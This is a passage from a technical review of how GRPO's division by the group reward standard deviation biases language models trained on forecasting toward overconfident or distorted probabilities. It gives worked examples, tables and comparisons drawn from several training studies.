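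The condition often holds when a model's forecasts are already roughly right. For example, suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's reports scatter slightly around those values, equally in every direction. With the Brier reward, the spread of rewards for each outcome is then proportional to the distance between the average report and certainty in that outcome. These distances are 0.62, 0.88 and 0.99, which is the order the condition requires. The effective target is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), which is overconfident.

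A different pattern of reports gives the opposite error for the same event. Suppose the reports are all close to one third for each outcome and differ only in the probability they give to the first. Any small increase in that probability lowers each of the other two by half as much. The Brier reward then changes twice as much if the first outcome happens as it does if either of the others happens, so the spreads are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. The condition fails because the first outcome, which is the likeliest, has the largest spread.

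| Outcome | True probability | Relative spread | True probability ÷ spread | Effective target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The target is flatter than the true distribution and gives the highest probability to the wrong outcome. The model can't fully match it because its reports always give the second and third outcomes equal probability. The update can change only the first outcome's probability, and the best value for that under the new target is one third, which is its current value. The correct update would raise it toward one half.

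Two reports show the stall. One assigns the three outcomes probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, and the other assigns them 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The second report scores 0.195 more than the first if the first outcome happens and 0.105 less if it does not. The first outcome has a probability of one half, so the second report scores 0.045 more on average. In a group containing one of each, dividing by the standard deviation makes the second report's advantage +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average advantage is zero.

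This follows from the linear-score formula. In a narrow cluster where the reports differ only in one outcome's share, the average advantage of a report is (2q − 1) · z, where q is now the true probability of that outcome. The update raises the share only if that outcome has more than a 50% chance. Suppose the favourite in a field of five candidates has a 40% chance. If the reports differ only in the favourite's share, the update would lower that share even if it started at 20%.

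Ye and colleagues therefore claim that the division distorts the target, not that it always causes overconfidence. Depending on the spreads, it can sharpen a forecast, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another. For a yes/no question, the target can only be too high or too low.

### Small groups

When the reports lie close together, the direction of the error does not depend on group size. The rewards are then almost linear in the reports, so each response's standardized reward is approximately its report's z-score within the group, with the sign reversed if the event does not happen. Raising a report raises its z-score in a group of any size, so if q is above one half, higher reports have higher average advantages.

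Group size matters more when the reports are spread out. With a group of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the reward difference. In a very large group, the sizes of the differences also matter, as Vojnovic and Yun showed in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025).

Because of this contrast, a policy that is safe in large groups can be biased in small ones. The uniform policy over whole percentages has the correct target of 0.70 in Bereket and Leskovec's groups of 1,000. In a group of two, each report's average advantage is 2q − 1 times the difference between the chance that it exceeds the other report and the chance that it falls below it. For q = 0.7, a report of 0.99 gets +0.40 and the correct report of 0.70 gets +0.16.

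A smaller example shows what happens in between. The model reports 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often, and the true probability is again 0.7. Under the Brier reward, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally good because both are 0.2 away from the true probability. The table gives their average advantages after dividing by the standard deviation.

| Group size | Report 0.1 | Report 0.5 | Report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
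| 2 | −0.27 | 0.00 | +0.27 |
| 3 | −0.39 | +0.07 | +0.32 |
| 4 | −0.46 | +0.14 | +0.33 |
| Very large | −0.64 | +0.32 | +0.32 |

In groups of four, the size Bereket and Leskovec used to train their language model, the more extreme report still gets more than twice the advantage of an equally good one. The large-group formula shows none of this bias because the two score spreads are equal for this policy.

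Larger groups help only to the extent that the large-group target is right. *SocialRL* (2026), on training language models for multi-turn social interaction, proves that the error in GRPO's expected update shrinks in proportion to 1/G, once the update is rescaled by the standard deviation. That theorem assumes one standard deviation for the rewards. A forecasting group has a different standard deviation for each outcome, so as the group grows the update converges to the effective target, which may be wrong.

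The result also need not change smoothly as group size increases. Gao and colleagues computed the final policy for their four-option task with a bonus for variety. The table shows the probability that this policy gives to the best option.

| Group size | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 |

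Dividing by the standard deviation has a large effect in groups of four, almost none in groups of six, and a moderate effect in groups of eight. Gao and colleagues also tested the model on reproducing the distribution of people's survey answers. The division raised the squared error from 0.181 to 0.207 in groups of four but made little difference in groups of two, where the error was about 0.5 with or without it.

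These rewards depend on the other responses in the group, so group size changes the result even without dividing by the standard deviation, and the numbers do not apply to forecasting. They are still a reason not to estimate the effect of the division in a group of four or eight by interpolating between a group of two and an infinitely large one.

### The constant ε and the size of the update

Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the updates large when the model's reports have almost converged. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training recommendation models with GRPO, shows that without ε the squared advantages in a group add up to G − 1 whenever the rewards are not all equal. (This uses the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator.) In a group of eight where seven rewards are equal and one is slightly higher, the response with the higher reward gets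 an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35. These advantages are the same however small the gap is, and match those for one fully correct answer among seven wrong ones.

Suppose a forecasting group contains seven reports of 0.70 and one of 0.71. The 0.71 report gets an advantage of +2.47 if the event happens and −2.47 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.7, its average advantage is almost +1, although its expected Brier reward is 0.0001 lower than that of the others. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would shrink as the reports converged. Because of the division, any remaining variation is enough to keep the reports drifting upward.

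A positive ε limits this effect only when the score spread is not much larger than ε. If the model reports whole percentages from 1 to 99 under a Brier reward, the smallest nonzero spread in a group of eight is about 0.0001, which is a hundred times the usual ε of one millionth.

With a much larger ε, the reports can come to rest between 0 and 1. For a narrow cluster with the Brier reward, setting the effective target equal to m gives

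ε · (m − q) = 2s · (2q − 1) · m(1 − m)

where s is again the standard deviation of the reports. If q = 0.7 and s = 0.05, the reports come to rest at 0.94 when ε = 0.01 and at 0.77 when ε = 0.1. When ε is one millionth, the solution is within 0.00001 of certainty. The resting point also depends on s, and it returns to the true probability as the reports move closer together. How much protection a given ε provides therefore depends on how much the model's reports still vary.

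## Which training tasks are affected

Dividing by the standard deviation distorts forecasts because one random outcome determines the rewards, and therefore the divisor, for the whole group. Many training tasks have no such shared outcome, so the division can change how fast a model learns them but not which response is best.

### Why sharing the outcome matters

If the trainer could rerun an event for every response, each report would have its own independent outcome. For example, if the event's true probability were 0.7, it would happen in about 70% of the reruns for a very large group. If half the responses reported 0.7 and half reported 0.9, the group's mean Brier reward would always be close to −0.23 and its standard deviation close to 0.29.

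One response's outcome barely affects these two numbers, so its divisor is the same whether or not its event happens. The average advantage of a report p is then

(expected score of p − mean) / (std + ε)

When each response in a large group is scored against its own independently drawn outcome, the average normalized advantage ranks reports in the same order as the expected score, so the true probability ranks first. For example, suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the responses report 0.7 while the other half report 0.9. Under the Brier score, the 0.7 reports get an average advantage of +0.07 and the 0.9 reports get −0.07. When the whole group shares one outcome, these averages become −0.4 and +0.4, so training favors the 0.9 report over the true probability.

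The group does have to be large, even when outcomes are independent. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes everything except which reward is higher. If its event happens, the 0.9 report earns −0.01, which beats both of the rewards that the 0.7 report can get (−0.09 and −0.49). The 0.9 report therefore still earns the higher reward 70% of the time, and its average advantage is +0.4.

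A training set records one outcome per question, and that outcome stays the same each time the question is used in training. Ye and colleagues note that their argument for proper scores does not require the outcome to change. The argument averages over questions that the model cannot tell apart, so an outcome is random for this purpose if the model cannot work it out from the information it has.

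The problem also affects tasks other than forecasting. Suppose a model is trained to give the probability that a 60-digit number is prime, but has no way to test the number. Although each answer is a mathematical fact, if 30% of the numbers that look alike to the model are prime, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as it does for an event with a true probability of 0.3. Bereket and Leskovec mention human preferences as another case. When a model predicts which of two texts a person will prefer, all its reports are scored against that one person's choice.

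### Mathematics with fixed answers

In mathematics training with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts relative to the others, but not which answer to a problem is best. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias, and it was one of their reasons for proposing Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which omits the division. The table shows how much the division enlarges the update.

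| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Update multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 of 8 or 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 32 of 64 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 of 64 or 63 of 64 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

In groups of 64 responses, a problem that the model solves once gets about four times the weight of one it solves half the time. For very large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives the weight as 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the success rate. Raising s from 1% to 2% on one problem counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another. A model that can't solve every problem may therefore end up solving different ones than it would without the normalization.

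Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length. Wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. They attribute this to removing the division by length, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

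Forecasting questions have a difficulty bias too, since scores spread more widely on some questions than on others. Normalization also weights the same question differently depending on whether the event happens. A model with enough capacity to answer every question perfectly would escape the difficulty bias, but it would still learn the wrong probabilities.

### Forecasts scored against a probability

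A developer can remove the outcome from the reward by scoring each report against an estimate of the true probability. If the estimate is 0.7 and the reward is minus the squared distance from it, a report of 0.7 gets 0 and a report of 0.9 gets −0.04. In a group with one of each, normalization always turns these rewards into +1 and −1. Each report has only one possible reward, so normalization cannot reweight outcomes. But the model learns to match the estimate even if it is wrong. With an estimate of 0.85, the 0.9 report would get the +1.

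Levy's 2025 University of Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used market prices as labels. The training questions were the 512 yes/no markets with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. Another language model wrote a short summary of the relevant news for each question. Levy trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 using GRPO with standard-deviation normalization, in groups of 16 responses. The reward was the average log score over the two outcomes, weighted by the probabilities implied by the market price.

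| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained for this | −0.62 | |

Higher scores are better, though the best possible score is below zero (−0.61 for a market at 70%). All three small models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic. The scores measure agreement with the market, so they don't show how well the models predicted the events. They also come from few runs, and the largest Qwen model's final score had a standard deviation of 0.275.

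Levy also compared probability labels with random outcomes directly, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the training rewarded answers for being close to the correct number. Another replaced the correct number with the result of a weighted coin flip, so a correct answer of 60 became a target of 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. A third rewarded only the format. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of the answers right with the correct numbers, 65% with the coin flips and 67.5% with the format reward alone.

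Levy concluded that random outcomes are too noisy to learn from efficiently. But the outcome-based runs still divided by the standard deviation, which tends to reward answers closer to 0 or 100 than the correct one. The coin-flip result therefore mixes the effect of noise with the effect of the division. In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division from these runs and says this weakens their results. Some of the runs predate Bereket and Leskovec's paper, and Levy did not know of the paper during the rest.

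Dividing by the standard deviation is a less natural explanation for another failure in the thesis. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, the models ended up answering 50% to everything. The division usually pushes closely spaced reports away from 50%, so noise or some other training problem seems a more likely cause.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate the chance that a team will win an American football game already under way. Training on the actual result of each game had failed, which they attribute to noisy outcomes and to updates that made the model's written reasoning incoherent. They therefore used as the label how often teams in a similar situation had won past games. They also prevented updates from training on the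 reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by masking it.

The resulting seven-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market. Its Brier score matched that of a simple table of win rates. The model was trained to reproduce this table, so training was unlikely to make it more accurate than the table. The market's Brier score was slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game that the model and the table did not have.

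Bereket and Leskovec object to probability labels in general because good estimates may not exist in advance, and training on them limits the model's chance to learn more precise ones. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias.

Probability labels remove the distortion completely only if the model can predict the label from its prompt. In one of Levy's examples, the news summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire had collapsed, as defined by the market's rules. The trained model answered 100%, while the market was at less than 1%.

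Suppose that summaries of a certain kind are labeled with a price of 5% seven times in ten and 90% the other three times. The average price is 30.5%, and a proper score would teach the model to report that if it were not divided by the standard deviation. With the division, a label above closely spaced reports pushes them up and a label below pushes them down, with the same force regardless of distance. The reports therefore settle at the median label, 5%, as they do under a linear score. When the labels are outcomes, each one is 0 or 1, so the median is also 0 or 1.

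### Confidence in the model's own answer

Some training asks for an answer and the probability that this answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward of this kind called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). If c is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

correct − (c − correct)²

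When the reward is 1 for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence, the best response is provably the answer most likely to be right, with its true chance of being right as the confidence. An answer with a 50% chance then earns 0.25 on average. If a log score replaced the Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer could earn more. With a confidence of 0 it would earn 0, while the answer with a 50% chance would earn −0.19 on average.

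Responses in a group can give different answers, so some may be right and others wrong. How much dividing by the standard deviation distorts the stated confidence depends on how much the answers vary. Suppose answer A is right for 70% of the questions that look like this one to the model, and answer B is right for the other 30%. Responses that choose A are equally likely to state a confidence of 0.7 or 0.9, and those that choose B state 0.3. The table gives the results for large groups. In its last row, the responses don't share an answer, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right.

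| Answers in the group | Standard deviation if A is right | Standard deviation if A is wrong | Effective target for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Three quarters A, one quarter B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Independent mistakes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

If every response gives the same answer, the task is a yes/no forecast about that answer, with the full distortion. Independent mistakes are the thought experiment with separate outcomes, so the target is right. (The standard deviation in that row is the same whether a particular response is right or wrong.)

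The target in the middle row is close to the true probability because a correct answer earns a point. That point creates a large gap between right and wrong responses whichever answer is right, and the gap makes up most of the standard deviation. With the Brier part alone, the target would be 0.90 even in this mixed group, because a confidence of 0.3 in B earns the same reward as a confidence of 0.7 in A.

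The protection can fade during training as the model settles on one answer to each question and its groups come to resemble the first row. This could happen in Damani and colleagues' data. They removed one or both key paragraphs from two thirds of the reading questions, and a model that makes the same guess in every response to such a question is in effect forecasting a shared outcome.

Damani and colleagues trained without dividing by the standard deviation. Compared with a model trained only for correct answers, RLCR reduced the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on the reading questions and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. RLCR's accuracy on the reading questions was nearly the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%. They write that dropping the division "might help with learning on examples where there are extreme miscalibrations". They took the change from Turtel, Franklin and colleagues,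 who trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Chandak, Goel and colleagues applied the same kind of reward to real events (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025). Their model, OpenForecaster, answers questions such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's next prime minister, and gives a probability that its answer is correct. They found that the Brier-based reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, so they added a second point for a correct answer. In the mixed group above, this would lower the target further, from 0.73 to 0.71.

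They also left out the division, because they expected the rewards in a group to vary little and found updates more stable without it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives the difficulty bias as its reason instead. In its test on an eight-billion-parameter model, removing the division raised the measure of faithful uncertainty expression by an average of 0.06. Dropping the division also removes the outcome-dependent scale, although that was not among the reasons given.

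### Format penalties and other mixed rewards

Damani and colleagues give their format reward the same weight as the calibration reward, and Ye and colleagues also subtract up to 0.5 for calls to tools that do not exist. Smaller formatting mistakes change the group's standard deviation, just as the responses with no usable answer did in the earlier example, and so rescale the reward of every forecast in the group.

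In one example, a large group of responses reports 0.7 and 0.9 equally often on an event with a true probability of 0.7. One response in ten loses 0.5 reward for a formatting mistake but still gives a usable forecast, and the mistakes are unrelated to the reports. The penalties add the same variance whether or not the event happens. They raise the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.04 to 0.155 if it happens and from 0.16 to 0.22 if it does not. The two standard deviations are then closer in relative terms, so the effective target drops from 0.90 to 0.77.

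The penalties also shrink the forecasts' effect on the advantage. If the event happens, the difference between the two reports changes the advantage by about 0.5, compared with 2 before, while a formatting mistake lowers it by 3.2. Once the model has learned the format, the penalties disappear and the target returns to 0.90. A developer could therefore see good calibration early in training and overconfidence later, without changing anything.

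*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason not to divide summed rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a task has two rewards, each 0 or 1, and a group has two responses. If one response earns nothing, the advantages are the same whether the other earns one reward or both. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the results, which preserves the difference.

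For a forecasting score, this would make things worse. The score's own standard deviation is again 0.04 or 0.16, so the target would be 0.90 regardless of the number of formatting mistakes. The format reward can safely have its own divisor because it does not depend on the outcome.

*GDPO* also tests GRPO without the division, on a task where a small model learned to call software tools. The correctness reward rose as much as with the new method, but the format reward failed to converge. A developer who drops the division to protect the forecasts should therefore check that the model still learns the format.

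## What training with and without the division has shown

The most direct test of the division is to train the same model twice, once with it and once without, and keep everything else the same. In a simulation, researchers can also set the true probabilities and measure how far the model's reports are from them. For real events they see only the outcomes, so they have to rely on calibration and average scores.

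### A simulation with known probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 yes/no questions and randomly assigned each to one of 20 categories. They drew a true probability for each category uniformly between 0 and 1, then used it to draw each question's outcome at random. Their simple "language model" takes the category as input and outputs a report from 1% to 99%, with a separate adjustable parameter for each pair of category and report. They trained it with the log reward.

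With the division, the model learned to report 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. Without the division, its reports closely matched the true probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation did about as well. PPO had an ECE of 0.005, and REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each response with the mean of the others, had an ECE of 0.002.

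An ECE of 0.239 is exactly what a complete collapse to the extremes should produce. A model that reports only 1% or 99% is in effect always 99% sure of its answer, and this one was right 75.1% of the time, which leaves a gap of 0.99 − 0.751 = 0.239. The collapse also agrees with the drift derived earlier for closely spaced reports.

The collapsed model scores poorly even on its own training reward. Its accuracy implies an average log reward of 0.751 · log 0.99 + 0.249 · log 0.01, or −1.15. Always reporting 50% would give −0.69, and picking one of the 99 reports at random would give −0.98.

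Clipping had almost no effect on calibration. Bereket and Leskovec trained each version with one update per batch, then with ten updates per batch under a loose and a very tight clipping threshold. The ECE was 0.239 in all three runs with the division and at most 0.005 in all three without it.

This experiment isolates the effect of the division better than any other, but the model writes no reasoning, and nothing it learns about one category carries over to another. A real language model might have behaved differently.

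### A language model predicting gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec therefore repeated the comparison on their gene-prediction task with Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The data came from a published experiment that reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. Each question described a pattern of gene activity by listing 15 marker genes. The model trained with the log reward on groups of four responses and went through the same questions up to 16 times. The test questions were about genes absent from the training data.

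The table gives the results. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher report than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half.

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
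| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

A model with 67% accuracy that reported only 1% or 99% would have an ECE of 0.32, so GRPO with the division came close to a full collapse here too. A difference of 0.25 in ECE is much too large to be sampling error, since the test set had about 1,400 questions with four responses each.

The choice of checkpoint makes GRPO with the division look somewhat worse than it had to. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three algorithms at the checkpoint with the best reward on validation questions, which was step 180 in each case. They also used step 180 for GRPO with the division, to see where it would converge, although its validation reward had started to fall early in training. A developer watching that reward would have stopped sooner and got a better model. But the other algorithms kept improving over the same period, so stopping early would also have cut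 off useful training.

The dataset is also easier than the real problem. Strong effects are rare in the original experiment, but Bereket and Leskovec balanced the questions so that half were positive. They also warn that a calibrated report does not mean the model's written reasoning handles uncertainty well.

### An agent that searches the news

Ye and colleagues ran the comparison on a much larger model and on forecasts of world events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them at a time, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, in groups of 16 responses. They trained one pair of models with the Brier reward and another with the log reward. The only difference within each pair was that one model was trained with the division and the other without it.

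They tested the models on 230 later events, most of which had more than two possible outcomes. Each model made four forecasts on each of several dates per event, for a total of 3,188 forecasts. The table shows the results after 39 training steps. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. For the log score, higher is better.

| Reward and version | Invalid forecasts | Brier score | Log score |
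|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, with the division | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier reward, without | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log reward, with the division | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log reward, without | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

Before this training, GLM-4.5-Air had a Brier score of 0.731 on these events, and giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the forecasts worse, and about as bad as equal probabilities. Both scores got worse under both rewards, so the model had not improved one score while worsening the other.

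Roughly half of the difference under the Brier reward comes from invalid outputs. A forecast with no usable probabilities is scored 2, the worst possible Brier score, and the model trained with the division produced 121 of these. Without each model's own invalid forecasts, the averages become about 0.714 and 0.672, and the gap shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.04. The two models trained with the log reward had about the same number of invalid forecasts, and the gap between them stays at 0.09 when those are left out.

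It is hard to say whether the division caused the 121 invalid forecasts. With the log reward, the model trained with the division made slightly fewer invalid forecasts than the one trained without it. One run may just have drifted into bad formatting.

Ye and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the two models in each pair only on forecasts where both gave a valid answer. That left 3,064 forecasts for the Brier reward and 3,165 for the log reward. The models trained without the division had significantly better scores in both pairs. The gap grew as training went on, as one would expect if each update pushes the reports a little further.

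They also split the Brier score into reliability and resolution, treating each possible outcome as its own yes/no forecast. Most of the worsening was in reliability. The models trained with the division were more confident, and their confidence was less justified. Theory alone does not predict this overconfidence for events with many outcomes.

The effective-target formula does not strictly apply to this agent because its responses may rely on different articles. The distortion still appeared, which suggests that it does not depend on the formula's simplifying assumptions. But the runs do not test whether the shift is as large as the theory predicts. The closest such test is the four-option task that Gao and colleagues studied, where the trained model ended within 0.01 of the predicted probabilities.

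Ye and colleagues trained only one pair of models per reward, which is the main weakness of their comparison. Their significance tests resample the test events, so they show that these particular models differ, but not that another pair trained with new random seeds would differ by the same amount. Repeating the runs would be expensive, since 120 steps of training take about 62 hours on 136 high-end graphics processors. The agreement between the results for the two rewards is a partial replication.

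### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy hardly changed in any of these comparisons. It was 75% with and without the division in the simulation, and 67% and 68% on the gene questions. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct (p = 0.099 under the Brier reward and 0.114 under the log reward).

On yes/no questions, the division may turn a report of 0.6 into 0.99, but this doesn't change accuracy because both count as a "yes". The next table shows how it changes the Brier score when the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the simulation. The table uses the ordinary yes/no score, which runs from 0 to 1.

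| | True probabilities reported | Only 1% or 99% reported |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.058 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.167 | 0.245 |

The collapsed model is right three times out of four, but its Brier score is hardly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always reporting 50%. Nearly three quarters of its loss comes from the reliability term. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in their agent, whose reports had moved toward the extremes without reaching them.

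The rest of the loss is in resolution, because a model with only two reports gives the same one for a 60% event as for a 95% event. AUROC reflects this part of the loss, and fell from 0.82 to 0.75 in the simulation and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the gene questions. A developer who tracks only accuracy would miss both kinds of loss.

The damage matters to anyone who acts on the probabilities. Suppose a model reports 99% for events that happen 70% of the time. A user who trusts it would pay 90 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, and would lose an average of 20 cents per contract.

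However, the division can reduce accuracy when an event has several possible outcomes, because it can make the model rank another outcome above the most likely one. Most of the events Ye and colleagues tested had several possible outcomes, but with only 230 events, they could have missed a small change in accuracy.

### Prediction-market questions and broken text

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods of training a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier reward. The training data were about 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. Two of the methods were GRPO with and without the division, using groups of four and otherwise identical settings.

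The other two methods were ReMax and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). ReMax subtracts a baseline from the reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the Brier scores on 3,300 test questions from the paper's first version.

| Training | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax | 0.197 | 0.190 to 0.204 |
| DPO | 0.205 | 0.197 to 0.213 |
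| GRPO without the division | 0.206 | 0.199 to 0.213 |
| GRPO | 0.210 | 0.200 to 0.220 |
| No further training | 0.214 | 0.207 to 0.221 |

Removing the division improved the Brier score by only 0.004, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The forecasts themselves differed much more clearly. With the division, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were in those ranges.

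The model's written reasoning often expressed less certainty than its forecast, which suggests overconfidence. A large share of extreme forecasts would not prove this alone, since some events are nearly certain. One response ended with "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Another gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron, after reasoning that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero". GRPO's interval in the table is also wider than the others, which is consistent with a large share of extreme forecasts, because their squared errors are close to either 0 or 1.

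Dropping the division did not by itself give good calibration in this experiment. The model's ECE was about 0.097, compared with 0.118 before training and 0.051 for ReMax. Bereket and Leskovec's result was much better, at 0.036. Turtel and colleagues went through their 10,000 questions only once, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting, so the model may have had too little training.

Some responses from the model trained without the division also switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, and others broke off into fragments such as "Lamar Jac . . . that". The Brier reward depends only on the final number, so garbled reasoning does not lower it. Turtel and colleagues had expected that GRPO without the division might be more sensitive to outliers and need extra protection, though they note that the Brier reward's limited range reduces this risk.

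One run is weak evidence that dropping the division causes gibberish. Ye and colleagues trained models without the division and found almost no invalid forecasts, although they checked only the final probabilities and not the quality of the reasoning. The Brier scores in the table are also a poor measure of gibberish, because a response with no readable probability counts as 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

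To keep longer training stable, Turtel and colleagues added guard-rails. An automatic scorer took away reward for out-of-place passages in other languages, nonsense text, and answers without an explanation. They also limited the length of responses and stopped runs early if necessary. They then trained on 100,000 more automatically generated questions. With the guard-rails and the larger dataset, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, and gibberish was rarer but did not disappear. Because they changed the data and the guard-rails together, we can't tell which helped more.

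The next table shows the results with the larger dataset, again from the first version. The model o1 is a reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| ReMax, single model | 0.195 | 0.044 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.197 | 0.050 |
| o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| No further training | 0.214 | 0.118 |

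After training on the larger dataset, GRPO without the division had a much lower ECE than after the smaller training run, and it matched o1's Brier score. Turtel and colleagues report no score for GRPO with the division on the larger dataset, so only the comparison with 10,000 questions isolates the effect of the division.

ReMax's lead is weak evidence that its baseline is better than the group mean, because its learning rate was twice GRPO's. The headline result also averages seven forecasts per question, which helps any forecaster because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but their mean of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. ReMax's averaged forecasts were 0.0037 better than those of GRPO without the division (p = 0.024), while a single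 ReMax model was only about 0.002 better. With 10,000 questions, the gap between single models was larger, at 0.009, but the learning rates differed there too.

The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in November 2025 uses a smaller test set of 1,265 questions and reports some different figures. The seven-forecast average now has a Brier score of 0.190, and Turtel and colleagues describe it as better than much larger frontier models, whereas in the first version it was statistically tied with o1. In simulated bets against the market prices, the ReMax average's profit fell from $127 in the first version to $52 in the published one, mostly because there were fewer questions. The profit per question is about 4 cents in both. GRPO without the division made $54 in the published version, so ReMax no longer has an advantage on this measure.

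### A system that improved with GRPO

Results from Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, seem to point the other way. They trained three small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on new questions every day. The models searched the web and gave a probability for an event due to resolve the next day, and the system updated the models once the outcomes were known. Training used the Brier reward and groups of four responses. Over eight days, the models' accuracy and Brier scores generally improved, and their ECE gradually fell.

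Han and colleagues probably kept the division. They say they used GRPO, cite the original paper, which includes the division, and don't mention removing it. Their software is a modified version of verl-tool, which builds on the training library verl. According to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the division is on unless developers switch it off.

If they did, better calibration over eight days is still compatible with the theory, because reports can move toward the true probabilities before they overshoot. The training was also short. The system used 500 questions a day and dropped about 36% of them on average because their outcomes weren't available in time. At that rate, the models learned from about 2,600 questions in total. Ye and colleagues' models had seen about twice as many groups by step 39, and each group was four times as large. Bereket and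 Leskovec's model had seen about 92,000 groups by step 180.

The improvement may also have come from the models learning to find more useful web pages, which would improve forecasts even if the probabilities were somewhat too extreme. Han and colleagues did not block prediction-market websites, so a model could also have learned to look up the market's odds and copy them, which would tend to improve its calibration.

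Han and colleagues did not train a second version with the other setting, so their results cannot show whether the division helped or hurt. The gains would be evidence against the theory only if they continued over a much longer run with the division known to be on.

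## Ways to avoid a scale that depends on the outcome

Dropping the division is the simplest way to restore the right target, but some other remedies keep a divisor and prevent it from changing the target. They all rely on the fact that subtracting a number that depends on the outcome leaves the target unchanged, while dividing by such a number changes it.

### Why a baseline is safer than a divisor

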